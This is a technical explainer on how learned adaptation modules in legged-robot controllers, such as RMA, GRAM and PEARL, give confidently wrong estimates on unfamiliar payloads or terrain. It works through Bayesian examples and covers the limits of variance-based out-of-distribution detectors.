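# Confident errors of learned adaptation modules on unfamiliar inputs, and the uncertainty methods used to detect them

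## What an adaptation module does and what its variance can mean

A learned adaptation module is a neural network that uses a robot's movement over the last second or so to estimate conditions its sensors do not measure, such as the weight of its load or the grip of the floor. A second network, the control policy, computes the next motor commands from this estimate and the current sensor readings. The module updates the estimate as the robot moves, so the same policy can make the robot walk differently on dry concrete and on oil without retraining.

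When someone puts a crate on a four-legged robot's back without entering its weight, the legs give a little more than usual as the policy sends each joint towards a target angle. The adaptation module uses the difference between commanded and actual movement to estimate the load. Engineers train the module in simulation on a preselected range of payloads. If the crate is heavier than anything in that range, the module still produces an estimate, because a network produces some output for every input. That estimate can be badly wrong, and nothing in it indicates the error.

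Researchers have tried to attach a variance to the estimate, hoping the variance will be large wherever the estimate is wrong. Whether this works depends a good deal on which variance they use, because at least three different quantities go by that name. There is no particular reason to expect two of them to change when a crate is outside the range.

### The two training stages

Later systems still follow the recipe introduced in *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021). The context, c, is the set of hidden conditions, which RMA represents as 17 numbers: three for the mass and position of the payload, twelve for the strength of the motors, one for friction and one for the height of the ground under the feet.

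Training starts with a teacher policy that has access to the true context, which is available in simulation because the simulator uses it to compute the physics. An encoder network f compresses the context into a short vector, the latent z = f(c), which has eight entries in RMA. The teacher receives z, the robot's current state and its previous action, and outputs target angles for the twelve joints. Reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward score) adjusts the encoder and the policy together, so z comes to hold the information about the context that helps the robot walk. The simulated robot, a Unitree A1 weighing about 12 kg, carried payloads of 0 to 6 kg.

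The teacher cannot run on the real robot because the true context is not available there. The A1 has joint encoders, a sensor for roll and pitch, and contact sensors in its feet, but none of these measures friction or the mass of a crate. Kumar and colleagues thought that walking the robot to collect even three to five minutes of calibration data in each new place might be impractical, because a robot on rocks without a good policy falls over and breaks.

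So the second stage trains the adaptation module, φ, to recover z from the history h, a short window of past states and actions (half a second of them in RMA). Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *GRAM*, a later system that adds a measure of uncertainty to the module, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{C}_{\text{ID}}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi, c)}\big[\,\|f(c_t) - \phi(h_t)\|^2\,\big]\Big]$$

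The simulated robot walks in a context drawn from the training set of contexts, and at every time step the loss penalises the squared distance between the true latent and the module's output. The encoder f stays fixed. This is ordinary supervised learning, since the simulator supplies both the history and the target.

If the teacher walks with the true latent while the training data are collected, the data contain only good trajectories, and on the real robot the module's own errors will soon cause stumbles that were absent from its training data. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the policy walk on the module's estimates from the start, when the module is still random. They pair the resulting histories with the true latents, retrain the module, and repeat until it converges. In simulated tests over slightly wider ranges than those used in training, the policy succeeded in 73.5% of runs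 with the module's estimates, compared with 76.2% with the true latent and 52.1% with no adaptation module.

Recent work still uses this recipe. *Humanoid Rickshaw Pulling* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a Unitree G1 humanoid to pull a loaded two-wheeled cart. The teacher has access to the cart's mass, the forces at the handles and the slope of the ground, and compresses them into twelve numbers. The student learns to estimate those numbers from the last 61 observations, a little over a second, on trajectories it generates itself. The paper adds a loss term that penalises differences between the student's actions and the teacher's, and a final round of reinforcement learning that adjusts the student to its own imperfect estimates. *Feeling Through the Load* (Mehta, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the warehouse robot. It uses the same squared-error regression for a quadruped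 whose payload rests unsecured on its back, and gathers data first from the teacher's walks and then from walks that use the module's own output.

Designers differ on what the module should output. Kumar and colleagues preferred a latent to physical quantities, partly because different combinations of physical parameters can have identical effects on everything the robot measures. A version that estimated the 17 numbers directly succeeded in only 56.5% of their simulated runs. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, chose physical quantities for their physical robot because an engineer can read them. Their module uses 0.4 seconds of history to estimate, among other things, the change in trunk mass in kilograms. They trained it on changes from −3 to +7 kg. The examples below use a mass estimate because an error in kilograms is easier to picture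 than an error in an eight-number latent.

### Familiar contexts and familiar histories

In-distribution means drawn from what training covered, and out-of-distribution (OOD) means everything else. Queeney and colleagues write C_ID for the set of training contexts and count every other possible context as OOD. With a training range of 0 to 6 kg, a 4 kg crate is in-distribution and a 10 kg crate is OOD. The label depends on the training range, so the 10 kg crate would be in-distribution after retraining with a range of 0 to 12 kg.

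The module never receives the context, though. Its only input is the history, and histories need a definition of their own. A history is in-distribution if walks in the training contexts, under the policy used to gather the data, produce histories like it with reasonable frequency:

$$p_{\text{train}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{C}_{\text{ID}}}\big[\,p(h \mid c, \pi)\,\big]$$

A history is OOD if this density is close to zero, though how close is a matter of judgement. The two definitions often agree, but a history can be OOD under either one without being OOD under the other.

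An OOD context can produce familiar histories. A 7 kg crate on a robot with unusually strong motors may make the legs sag about as much as a 5 kg crate on a robot with ordinary ones. The same covariation led the RMA team to prefer a latent. A heavy crate may also leave few traces in the history if the robot is standing still. According to the rickshaw paper, the student needs a history because single observations from the humanoid can be similar under different loads. A longer history helps to separate such cases but may not separate all of them.

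A familiar context can also produce an unfamiliar history. For example, the crate may weigh 3 kg, well inside the range, but then a forklift bumps the robot or a joint sensor sticks. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines OOD deployment broadly enough to include such cases, since its definition covers corrupted observations and faulty execution of actions as well as changed dynamics.

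The module's estimate and any variance computed from its input depend only on the history h. If a 10 kg crate and a 5 kg crate produce the same history, they produce the same estimate and the same variance, whatever the method. A detector that uses this variance can therefore work only when the history itself is unfamiliar.

### Three quantities called variance

The standard adaptation module does not output a variance. RMA's version turns each time step into 32 numbers, passes them through three convolution layers that combine information across time, and ends in a linear layer whose eight outputs are the whole result. Any variance has to come from an added method, and its meaning depends on that method.

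Start with a case in which the history is simply not informative enough. Suppose that a certain history fits a 3 kg crate and a 5 kg crate equally well, and no other crate in the training range. The output with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 4 kg, which is then wrong by 1 kg every time. More training does not help, since the missing information is not in the history. The spread of contexts that remain possible given the history, on the assumption that the true one lies in the training range, is the belief width:

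$$\text{Var}\big[f(c) \mid h,\; c \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{ID}}\big]$$

In the example it is 1 kg². *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025), which concerns computer systems rather than robots, gives the general rule that the expected squared error of a single-number estimate cannot fall below the variance of the target given the input, and that hiding relevant features from the input raises this minimum. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) seem to have encountered this limit on the two-legged robot Cassie in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*. Their module's regression error never became low enough during training, and they suggest that the history may not fully determine the latent.

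Belief width is a property of the problem, and a network does not output it unless somebody trains one to. The usual attempt is a variance head, a second output σ²(h) beside the estimate μ(h). For each entry of the latent, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(h) + \frac{(z - \mu(h))^2}{2\,\sigma^2(h)}$$

A small σ² makes the second term very large when the error is large, while a large σ² increases the logarithm term. The best σ² is the average squared error on training histories like h. People call this value predicted noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, meaning spread that more training data would not remove.

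"Noise" is a slightly misleading word here, because the simulator supplies the exact latent, without measurement error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) deals with the same situation in networks that stand in for engineering simulations. When a fixed input always gives the same target, the fitted variance reflects what the network fails to reproduce, not physical randomness. An adaptation module's variance is likely to combine belief width with the module's own misfit. For the history that fits both 3 and 5 kg, a well-trained variance head would output about 1 kg².

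No training example constrains the variance that an adaptation module predicts on an unfamiliar history. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) defines aleatoric uncertainty only where the training inputs have support. In the image experiments of *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), predicted noise stayed roughly constant when the test images came from an unrelated dataset, while uncertainty about the model itself rose. Those experiments did not use robot histories, but the same reasoning applies to them.

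Disagreement is the variance between several functions that all fit the training data. Train five modules from different random starting points and feed them the same history. On familiar histories the loss pulls all five towards the same answer. Far from the training data nothing pins them down, so their outputs may scatter. This is a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which function is right. If each of M modules has an estimate μ_m and a variance head σ_m², the two kinds of spread add up, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) sets out for regression in general:

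$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}(h) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \sigma_m^2(h) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \big(\mu_m(h) - \bar{\mu}(h)\big)^2$$

The left sum is the predicted noise, averaged over the modules, and the right sum is the disagreement. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are best read as working names for these two terms. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), which applies this split to networks that predict the energies of atomic structures, uses the labels this way and does not claim that each term isolates one source of uncertainty.

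For the crate that could weigh 3 or 5 kg, five modules might output 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 kg. Their disagreement is only 0.004 kg², although the belief width is 1 kg², because all five have learned the same average even though the history doesn't show which weight is correct. If the crate instead weighs 10 kg and the modules output 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 kg, the disagreement is 2 kg², which someone could notice. If all five output about 6 kg, the disagreement is tiny, but they are all wrong by about 4 kg.

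Of the three quantities, only disagreement could signal novelty by design. Belief width is calculated on the assumption that the context is not novel, and predicted noise has no training signal outside the data. Either might still rise on a strange history, but an engineer has no reason to count on it, and both also rise on ordinary histories that are ambiguous. Disagreement rises only if the history is unfamiliar and the functions extrapolate differently. GRAM's module is meant to produce this kind of variance from one network by adding an epinet, a part that takes a random input.

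### Confidently wrong, and how to count alarms

An estimate is confidently wrong when its error is large but its variance is within the range seen on in-distribution histories. The comparison is necessary because a raw variance has no natural scale. A variance of 0.02 in a latent code might be unusually high for one module and normal for another. For this reason, Queeney and colleagues compare their variance with values collected from the training contexts.

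The standard split of squared error shows why the combination is possible. In the form used in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), mean squared error equals squared bias plus the variance of the true values. If a crate weighs 10 kg and the estimate is 6 kg, the true value does not vary, so all of the error is bias, and the squared bias is 16 kg². None of the variance formulas above contains a term for bias.

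Measuring "large error" takes care when the module outputs a latent. The encoder f had the same limited training as the rest of the system, so f(c) for a 10 kg crate is itself an extrapolation, and the policy never learned to use it. For a hazard missing from the list of 17 numbers, such as a locked leg joint, f has no input that represents it. In such cases, the error has to be judged in physical units or by how the robot walks.

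A detector turns the variance v(h) into a yes-or-no flag by comparing it with a threshold t. Two rates describe how well that works:

$$\text{false alarm rate} = P\big(v(h) > t \mid \text{in-distribution}\big), \qquad \text{detection rate} = P\big(v(h) > t \mid \text{OOD}\big)$$

Lowering the detector's threshold raises both its detection rate and its false alarm rate, so either rate is nearly meaningless without the other. A detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, but its false alarm rate is also 100%. Even a small false alarm rate can produce many false flags. RMA's module updates its estimate ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 360 false flags an hour.

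Whether a low detection rate is a safety failure depends on how many of the unflagged inputs come with a large error. The rickshaw policy trained on total cart masses of 20 to 60 kg and still pulled 115 kg on hardware, so a detector that failed to flag that load would have done no harm. The measured rate also depends on whether the experimenter labels inputs as OOD by context or by history. If the label is based on context, an OOD context with familiar histories counts as a miss, even though no history-based detector could have caught it.

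Published tests often add two further measures, detection delay and AUC. Detection delay is the time from the change to the flag. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect separation). *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) uses both, along with the false alarm rate. These measures can mislead if in-distribution scores change over time. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, the scores of fault-free runs drifted with the phase of the episode, so a detector's measured performance could improve merely because time had passed. The paper therefore compared each score after the fault with the score at the same time step of a fault-free run that started from the same random seed.

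## Why correct inference from a limited training range can be narrow and wrong

An adaptation module can be confidently wrong even if nothing went wrong in its training. A module with unlimited capacity and simulated data would reach the lowest possible squared error on the training contexts. For any history, it would output the average latent over those contexts, weighted by each context's probability given that history, just as the best estimate for the crate of 3 or 5 kg was 4 kg.

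Statisticians use the same method outside robotics. In *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics*, Rödder, Hentschel and Engelke (2025) study networks that learn from simulated data to estimate the parameters of the model that generated a dataset. Their ideal network computes this same conditional average. *ForwardFlow* (2026) gives the Bayesian interpretation: if the training distribution is treated as a prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing any data), the network's output is the mean of the posterior (the probabilities after seeing the data). An engineer who trains on payloads of −1 to 3 kg has therefore chosen a prior that gives zero probability to anything heavier.

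The ideal module outputs an average of values between −1 and 3 kg, so it never outputs 9 kg. An average of latents likewise stays inside the region that the training latents span, and it may match no context. *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a physical example, plotting how far a quadruped's sideways velocity and roll rate depart from a simple model under lateral forces of 0, 30 and 60 N. The average over the pooled data falls between the three groups, and it moves if the share of samples from each group changes, even if the robot responds to each force in the same way as before.

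Real networks fall short of this ideal. Rödder and colleagues split a network's expected error into the ideal estimator's error, the error from what the network cannot represent, and the error from having finitely many simulations. All three are averages over the training distribution, so errors on a 9 kg crate don't count toward any of them. The review *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) also notes some discrepancy between trained networks and the ideal. On a history far from the training data, the discrepancy could be large, and a real module might output 5 kg or even 9 kg. The ideal module is still worth studying because better training cannot fix its failures.

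### A 9 kg payload

Queeney and colleagues trained on added masses of −1 to 3 kg (a negative value makes the trunk lighter than standard) and used 9 kg as one of their hard tests. Suppose that training draws payloads uniformly from this range, and that everything the history reveals about mass amounts to one reading r with a standard error of 0.5 kg. The 0.5 kg is an assumption made for the calculation. Bayes' rule then gives a belief over the payload c:

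$$p(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-(r-c)^2/(2\cdot 0.5^2)\big)}{\int_{-1}^{3}\exp\!\big(-(r-c')^2/(2\cdot 0.5^2)\big)\,dc'} \qquad \text{for } -1 \le c \le 3$$

and zero everywhere else. If the payload is 1 kg and the reading is 1, the ends of the range are four standard errors away and hardly matter. The belief is a bell curve centred on 1 kg with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg.

Now put 9 kg on the robot and let the reading be 9, exactly right. Write c = 3 − u, where u is the distance below the top of the range. The exponent in the numerator becomes

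$$-\frac{(6+u)^2}{0.5} = -72 - 24u - 2u^2$$

The −72 is the same for every permitted payload, so it cancels against the denominator. For small u the last term is negligible, which leaves a belief proportional to exp(−24u) that drops by a factor of e about every 42 grams. With the last term included, the belief has a mean of 2.96 kg and a standard deviation of 0.041 kg, and 95% of its probability lies between 2.88 and 3 kg. The estimate is wrong by 6 kg, and its standard deviation is a twelfth of what it was for the familiar payload.

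Intermediate payloads show a steady trend. Each row assumes that the reading equals the true payload.

| True payload (kg) | Mean of belief (kg) | Standard deviation (kg) | Error of mean (kg) | Distance from reading to range (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 0.17 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.92 | 0.08 | 3.08 | 6 |
| 9 | 2.96 | 0.04 | 6.04 | 12 |

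The belief narrows because Bayes' rule compares permitted payloads only with each other. With a reading of 1, a payload of 1.0 kg is about 2% more probable than one of 0.9 kg. With a reading of 9, a payload of 3.0 kg is eleven times as probable as one of 2.9 kg, although either payload would almost never produce that reading. A detector that relied on a wide belief to signal novelty would rank the 9 kg crate as the safest case in the table.

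Better sensors make this worse. Far outside the range, the standard deviation of the belief is roughly the squared standard error divided by the distance to the range, here 0.25/6. Halving the standard error to 0.25 kg halves the spread for a familiar payload but cuts the spread for the 9 kg payload to a quarter, about 10 grams. Bochkina and Green (2014) prove a general result of this kind in *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models*. With n observations, the spread of a belief normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but at a boundary where the likelihood is still rising, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A flat prior then gives the belief the exponential shape found above. Their theorem assumes the true value is on the boundary, but the same slope of the likelihood produces the same shape when the true value is 6 kg beyond it.

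### The least bad permitted answer

Nothing about this depends on payloads. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that with enough data, and under certain conditions, the belief of a reasoner with a wrong model ends up on a set of values that he called the asymptotic carrier. Which set depends on the model, on what the prior permits and on the real source of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that belief gathers near the permitted answers with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If g is the real distribution of histories, the divergence for context c is

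$$\text{KL}(g \,\|\, p_c) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim g}\big[\log g(h) - \log p(h \mid c)\big]$$

the average amount by which the true distribution outscores context c in log probability. In the payload example it equals (9 − c)²/0.5, which is 72 at 3 kg. That is a terrible score, but every other permitted payload has a worse one.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that the effect of a wrong prior fades as data accumulate, provided the prior doesn't rule out the truth. If the model itself leaves out the truth, the effect generally persists, and the resulting intervals contain the right answer less often than they should. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) adds that with a wrong prior there are always some false hypotheses that often receive high probability. The hypothesis "the payload is at most 3 kg" is an extreme case, since its probability stays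 at 1 whatever the history.

One common remedy, which Jewson reviews, is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1, which widens the belief by reducing the influence of the data. But as w approaches zero, the belief only returns to the uniform prior, whose standard deviation is 1.15 kg. No distribution on a 4 kg interval can have a standard deviation above 2 kg, so no reweighting within the range can represent an error of 6 kg.

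A belief that excludes the truth can be wide. Berk's set can contain several values, and the belief need not settle on one. Suppose that training had used two payload ranges, −1 to 3 kg and 15 to 19 kg. At a reading of exactly 9, the values 3 and 15 fit equally badly, and the belief is split between them with a standard deviation of about 6 kg, which would look like a warning. If the reading is instead 9.1, a change well within its noise, the odds become more than a hundred to one in favour of 15 kg. The spread then no longer gives a warning, and the estimate is again wrong by about 6 kg.

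The least bad answer can also lie in the middle of the range. A hazard missing from the list of hidden conditions, such as a locked joint, might fit best as a moderate payload with one weak motor. In the standard case that Jewson describes, the belief is then approximately a bell curve around this wrong answer and narrows normally with more data, so an engineer would see nothing unusual in it.

The theorem of Kleijn and van der Vaart assumes independent observations, but a robot's observations are not independent, because each state follows from the last and the robot's actions depend on its current estimate. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) point out in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that when agents act on a wrong model and learn from the consequences, their actions sometimes never settle. A walking robot's belief could therefore behave in more complicated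 ways in the long run than the theorem describes. This does not affect the 9 kg calculation, because it uses a single history and does not take a limit.

### Misfit reveals what the belief hides

The factor exp(−72) that cancelled in the calculation was the evidence of the error. It is in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which measures how probable the observed history is under all the training contexts together. Up to a constant, the denominator is p_train(h), the density whose near-zero values define an OOD history. In the payload example, this density is 0.25 per kg at a reading of 1 and about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ per kg at a reading of 9. Because Bayes' rule divides by the denominator, the resulting belief doesn't show how small it was.

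A misfit check measures how well the best permitted answer explains the data. The best permitted payload here is 3 kg and the reading is 9 kg, with a standard error of 0.5 kg, so the reading is 12 standard errors away. An alarm set at 3 standard errors would detect the 9 kg crate almost every time. Its false alarm rate would be about 0.1% for a 3 kg crate and lower for any other familiar payload. It would detect a 4 kg crate only 16% of the time, but the payload estimate would then be off by only about 1 kg.

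On a robot, the check needs a predictor, which the standard adaptation module lacks. The module maps a history to an estimate, but the check requires predicting what the history should look like under that estimate. An engineer could run the simulator with a 3 kg crate and compare the simulated sag of the legs with the real sag, or train a separate network to predict the next state. Either predictor will make errors, and a simulator never matches the hardware exactly, so the threshold has to allow for some misfit even with familiar crates.

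A related method in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compares the ordinary Bayesian posterior with one fitted for predictive accuracy. In a seismic test, the two nearly coincided when the model used the correct sensor positions and differed clearly when it used incorrect ones. In the central part of the map, the ordinary posterior was wider, so a wrong model does not consistently make it wider or narrower.

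### PEARL's product of Gaussians

RMA's module outputs a single point, but some other systems learn to output a probability distribution. The best known is probably PEARL. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou et al., 2019) introduced it for agents that must infer a new task from a few episodes, such as running at a target speed or controlling a body with altered dynamics. PEARL's encoder is trained on the reinforcement learning loss plus a penalty for deviating from a standard Gaussian, without a teacher's latent to copy.

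The encoder reads one transition at a time (a state, an action, the reward and the next state). For transition n it outputs a Gaussian over the latent with centre μ_n and standard deviation σ_n, and the belief is the product of all N Gaussians:

$$q(z \mid h) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_n, \sigma_n^2)$$

The order of the transitions makes no difference. Rakelly and colleagues reasoned that if the agent observes the full state, an unordered collection of transitions is enough to identify the task. A product of Gaussians is again a Gaussian, with

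$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_{n} \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_{n} \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}$$

The formula for the variance does not include the centres, so every added transition increases 1/σ² and narrows the belief, whether or not the transitions agree.

If ten factors each have a standard deviation of 1 and are all centred on 5, their product has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.32, which is sensible. If five are centred on 0 and five on 10, the product has the same mean and standard deviation, even though 5 is now five standard deviations from the centre of every factor.

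This is the correct way to combine ten independent readings of one fixed quantity with known noise. Problems arise when no single permitted value could have produced all ten. For example, if a robot steps from concrete onto foam halfway through the recorded transitions, half the readings concern one floor and half the other.

The network also computes σ_n, so in principle it could output a large value for an unfamiliar transition, and the belief would then narrow less. But it computes each σ_n from a single transition, so a conflict between transitions cannot affect it. σ_n is also as unconstrained on unfamiliar transitions as a variance head's output is on unfamiliar histories.

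The misfit is easy to compute from PEARL's existing outputs. It is the sum of the squared distances of the centres from the combined mean, each divided by σ_n². Ten readings that agree to within their noise give a total of about 9, while the five readings at 0 and five at 10 give 250. PEARL's factors are learned rather than measured noise levels, so an engineer would compare the total with its usual values on familiar histories instead of with 9.

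PEARL's procedure in a new task includes no such check. The agent samples a latent from its belief, acts on it for an episode, updates the belief with the new transitions and samples again. As the belief narrows, the agent explores less, and the narrowing is supposed to mean that it has learned which task it faces. This is reasonable if new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, as the paper assumes, but that assumption gives no reason to treat the belief's variance as a sign of novelty.

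### A limit on every detector that reads only the history

Checking for misfit is better than looking at the width of the belief, but some novel contexts will get past any check. Write P for the distribution of familiar histories and Q for the distribution of novel ones. Whatever method a detector uses, in the end it flags some set A of histories. Its false alarm rate is P(A), and its detection rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap in probability that any set of histories can show:

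$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \max_{A}\,\big|Q(A)-P(A)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |q(h)-p(h)|\,dh$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Since the gap for the detector's own set cannot exceed the largest gap,

$$\text{detection rate} \;\le\; \text{false alarm rate} + \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

This holds for ensembles, dropout, epinets and misfit checks. Random draws inside the detector do not help, because they only average over different sets A.

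When a floor is more slippery than any in training, the low friction doesn't affect the robot's history until a foot slips, because the floor pushes back on a foot that isn't slipping in the same way whatever the friction coefficient. Suppose the robot walks gently and slips in one history out of ten, and the other nine are just like histories from a familiar floor. The total variation distance between the distributions of histories from the two floors is then at most 0.10, so a detector with a 1% false alarm rate can flag at most 11% of the histories from the slippery floor, however good its uncertainty estimate is.

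Even the best possible detector may fall well below this limit. In the payload example, the distance between readings from a 3.5 kg crate and readings from the training mix is 0.85. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the limit is therefore 86%, but the best detector, which flags every reading above about 3.5 kg, catches only 49% of the crate's readings. For the 9 kg crate, the distance is practically 1, so the inequality rules out nothing, and if a detector misses this crate, the cause is its method.

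The overlap can be total when a change in motor strength has the same effect as a change in load, as with the 7 kg crate on strong motors. Suppose the sag of the legs depends only on total weight divided by motor strength. A 12 kg robot carrying 6.75 kg with normal motors then sags exactly as much as the same robot carrying 3 kg with motors at 80% strength, since 18.75/1 = 15/0.8. The training ranges that Queeney and colleagues used, which include motor strengths from 80% to 120%, cover the lighter load but not the heavier one. If the history shows only sag, the distance between these two contexts is zero, and any detector flags them equally often. The misfit is also zero, and the ideal estimate of 3 kg is 3.75 kg too low for the heavier load. On a real robot, the extra mass would also change how the trunk accelerates, so a brisk walk could separate the two cases.

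Timing can have the same effect. Until a robot's foot first lands on foam, its history comes entirely from solid floor, so no detector that reads only this history can detect the foam in advance. In the hardware trials of Queeney and colleagues, many failures of the ordinary adaptive policy happened when the surface changed, for example when the robot first stepped onto foam or a slippery whiteboard. Their module reads 16 time steps at 50 per second, about a third of a second. After the foot lands, the history takes that long to fill with data from the new surface, and the robot has to stay upright in the meantime.

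## Why a network can map an unfamiliar history to a familiar estimate

The history of a robot carrying 9 kg is unfamiliar, so a detector could in principle recognise it. But most uncertainty methods work on what a trained network computes from the history, and the network can discard the information that makes the history unfamiliar. Unlike the ideal module, a trained network also extrapolates, and how it extrapolates affects both the estimate and the disagreement between several modules.

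### Straight lines outside the data

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes an affine function in each, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if you multiply any input x by an ever larger number α, the result eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on

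$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a$$

where V holds the weights of that region and a its constants.

In a classifier, f gives one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Once the network is affine, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to α, so the probability of one class tends to 1. Hein and colleagues show that this happens in almost every direction, provided no region gives two classes identical weights. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce confidence, does not change the limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) prevents this overconfidence by adding an extra class whose score dominates far from the data.

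An adaptation module has no softmax, since it does regression. Take two modules trained separately. Beyond the point where both have entered their last region, their outputs differ by

$$f_1(\alpha x) - f_2(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(V_1 - V_2)\,x + (a_1 - a_2)$$

This difference is also affine. The disagreement is proportional to the square of the difference, so it eventually grows like α² unless the two slopes along x are exactly equal, in which case it stays constant. Exact equality would be a coincidence, so an ensemble of ReLU modules should disagree strongly if the input is far enough away.

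A trained ReLU network's predictions become nearly linear soon after its inputs leave the training range. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, fitted lines to the predictions of such networks outside that range and always found an R² above 0.99. The networks extrapolated correctly when the true function was linear and the training data covered every direction from the origin. The errors were much larger when one input had been constant throughout training.

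Extrapolating in a straight line does little to improve the estimate for the 9 kg crate. Suppose the module's only input is the reading r from the earlier payload example, and that it has learned the ideal estimate wherever it has data. Only about one training reading in a thousand exceeds 4 kg. At 4 kg the ideal estimate is 2.81 kg, and it rises by only about 0.11 kg for each further kilogram of reading. A module that continues along this line therefore outputs 3.4 kg at a reading of 9 kg, which is 5.6 kg too low.

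Whether two such modules disagree depends on their slopes at the edge of the data. With slopes of 0.05 and 0.20, they would output 3.06 and 3.81 kg. Their disagreement would be 0.14 kg², far above the 0.004 kg² of the five modules that had learned the same average, so a detector could pick it up. With slopes of 0.11 and 0.12, the disagreement is only 0.0006 kg². The slopes probably differ somewhat because data are sparse near the edge, but training does nothing to make them differ.

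### Why real histories rarely get that far

The growth of α² requires inputs that can grow. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Robot histories are also limited, because joints have mechanical stops, motors have a maximum torque, and control software often clips readings to a fixed range before the network receives them.

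The 9 kg crate doesn't come near these limits. If total weight divided by motor strength again determines how far the legs sag, the largest ratio in training is 18.75, for a 3 kg crate on motors at 80% strength. The 9 kg crate on normal motors gives 21, which is only 12% more (α = 1.12), so a theorem about the limit as α goes to infinity is of little use here.

The growth also depends on the type of unit. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the ReLU network continued at roughly the slope it had at the edge. A network of sigmoid units, which level off for both large and small inputs, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, levels off on one side only, but 14 of 15 trained GELU networks grew on both sides because they contained units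 facing in both directions.

Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, can also remove the growth from ReLU networks. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network, trained to convergence, bounds the network's expected output at any distance from the data. In their tests on networks with two layers of 128 units, outputs soon levelled off outside the training range, while the same networks without normalisation continued in a straight line. The guarantee also depends on gradient descent, since they constructed a normalised network in which some weights minimise the training loss but still give arbitrarily large outputs. A bounded output is safer for a robot, but if every module's output levels off, the disagreement between modules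 also stops growing.

Errors may be harder to detect in networks with many inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets and found that outputs drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. Under squared error, that guess is the average training target, which is 1 kg for payloads spread evenly between −1 and 3 kg. Such an estimate would look ordinary, and separately trained modules would presumably agree on it because they share the same average. Rocha and colleagues consider a plausible constant in some respect more dangerous than a runaway output because it arouses less suspicion.

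Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produced features that lay partly outside the directions to which the next layer's weights respond, so the signal shrank from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominated its output. They also found exceptions, such as images altered on purpose to fool the network. A history of sixteen time steps with twelve joint angles each is not a small input, since it has at least 192 numbers, but whether unfamiliar histories cause the same drift as unfamiliar images is an open question.

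One of their results favours the variance head. In networks trained to predict both a mean and a variance, the predicted variance rose as the inputs became stranger, because the best constant answer is a distribution as wide as the training targets. In the payload example that would be 1.33 kg², against 0.25 kg² for an ordinary 1 kg crate. The rise is not dependable, though, since it did not appear in the image experiments of *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*

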